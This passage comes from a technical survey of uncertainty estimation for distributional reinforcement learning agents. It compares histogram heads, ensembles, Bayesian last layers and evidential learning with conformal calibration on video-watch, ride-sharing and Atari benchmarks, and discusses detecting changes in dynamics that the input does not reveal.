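This stops the collapse to one bin but does not flatten the histogram. Along a line away from the data, $m_i$ and $s$ both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. In the three-bin example, if $s$ grows by 0.2 per unit of distance, the bin probabilities approach 0.03, 0.16 and 0.80. The 10% CVaR settles at about 3.4 instead of rising to 10. The most probable bin is still 10, because dividing all scores by the same positive number never changes their order. An agent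 can do better by using $s^2$ itself as a warning signal.

The models in these experiments predict how long people watch short videos (WeChat and KuaiRec) and an outcome of ride-sharing trips (Uber). The first three columns of the table give the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to what happened. The last column gives the calibration error on the Uber data, where examples are sparse.

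| Histogram head | WeChat | KuaiRec | Uber | Calibration error, Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.920 | 1.398 | 2.533 | 0.080 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.898 | 1.388 | 2.331 | 0.051 |
| Bayesian last layer | 1.919 | 1.387 | 1.784 | 0.007 |

On the sparse data, the Bayesian layer did much better than the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation, and it adds less than 0.1% to the number of parameters. Another method with distance-preserving layers but a different last layer did almost as well on Uber, at 1.789, so preserving distances in the earlier layers may matter more than the Bayesian treatment. On WeChat, the estimated ignorance was highest for users with fewer than 20 recorded interactions and fell steadily as their history grew.

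These are predictions of fixed labels. In a value network, the last layer's uncertainty estimate would cover only how well the layer fits the bootstrapped target. It would leave out uncertainty about later states, as an ensemble with shared targets does.

### Evidence and coverage

Evidential learning also uses one network, which outputs the strength of its own evidence. Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, add it to an agent with a quantile head. For each prediction the network produces a mean and three further numbers, $v$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which

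$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{v(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The number $v$ acts as a count of observations. With $\beta = 8$, $\alpha = 3$ and $v = 4$, the variance from chance is 4 and the variance from ignorance is 1. Training penalises strong evidence when the prediction is wrong.

Stutts and colleagues combine this with conformal calibration, but include the interval adjustment in the training loss instead of making it afterwards on held-out data. The guarantee requires new data to resemble the calibration data, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps encountering new situations.

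Their toy test shows both effects. They trained a network on inputs between −3 and 3 and tested it on a wider range. The estimated uncertainty was moderate inside the training range and very high outside it, so it could be used to identify unfamiliar inputs, but those inputs still caused the intervals to miss their 90% coverage.

Even the detection may have been partly luck. The network computes $v$ from a raw score, which, like any other raw score, eventually changes at a constant rate as inputs move away from the data. If the score falls, $v$ goes to zero and the epistemic variance rises, other things being equal. If it rises, $v$ grows, and the network reports more and more evidence for inputs unlike those it was trained on. The penalty for false evidence applies only to training inputs, so it cannot rule this out. In the comparison on the Uber data, an evidential method built on bell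 curves had the highest calibration error, 0.120.

On five simplified Atari games, the agent learned faster than the one by Clements and colleagues. Its best single-episode score was higher in four, for example 199 against 95 in Seaquest, and slightly lower in Freeway. Stutts and colleagues had switched off sticky actions, which removes one source of chance from the games. High scores are also mainly evidence of good exploration.

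### Changes that the input does not show

All the methods that estimate ignorance before acting do so from the input. They can react to a new room or a strange camera image, but a change in the environment's dynamics may not alter the input. Suppose someone polishes the floor under a delivery robot. The camera image looks the same, so the ensemble members still agree and the Bayesian layer's uncertainty stays low, even though every prediction is now wrong. Deep sea, the cliff grid and the two loops do not test this case because their rules never change.

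The robot can notice such a change only by comparing predictions with results. If its 10% quantiles are right, about 2 of the next 20 returns should fall below them, and the chance of 7 or more doing so is only about 1 in 400. Seven low returns would therefore be good evidence that the floor, or something else, has changed. But this check works only if the head's quantiles were accurate before the change, and the robot may already have fallen seven times by the time it detects the problem.
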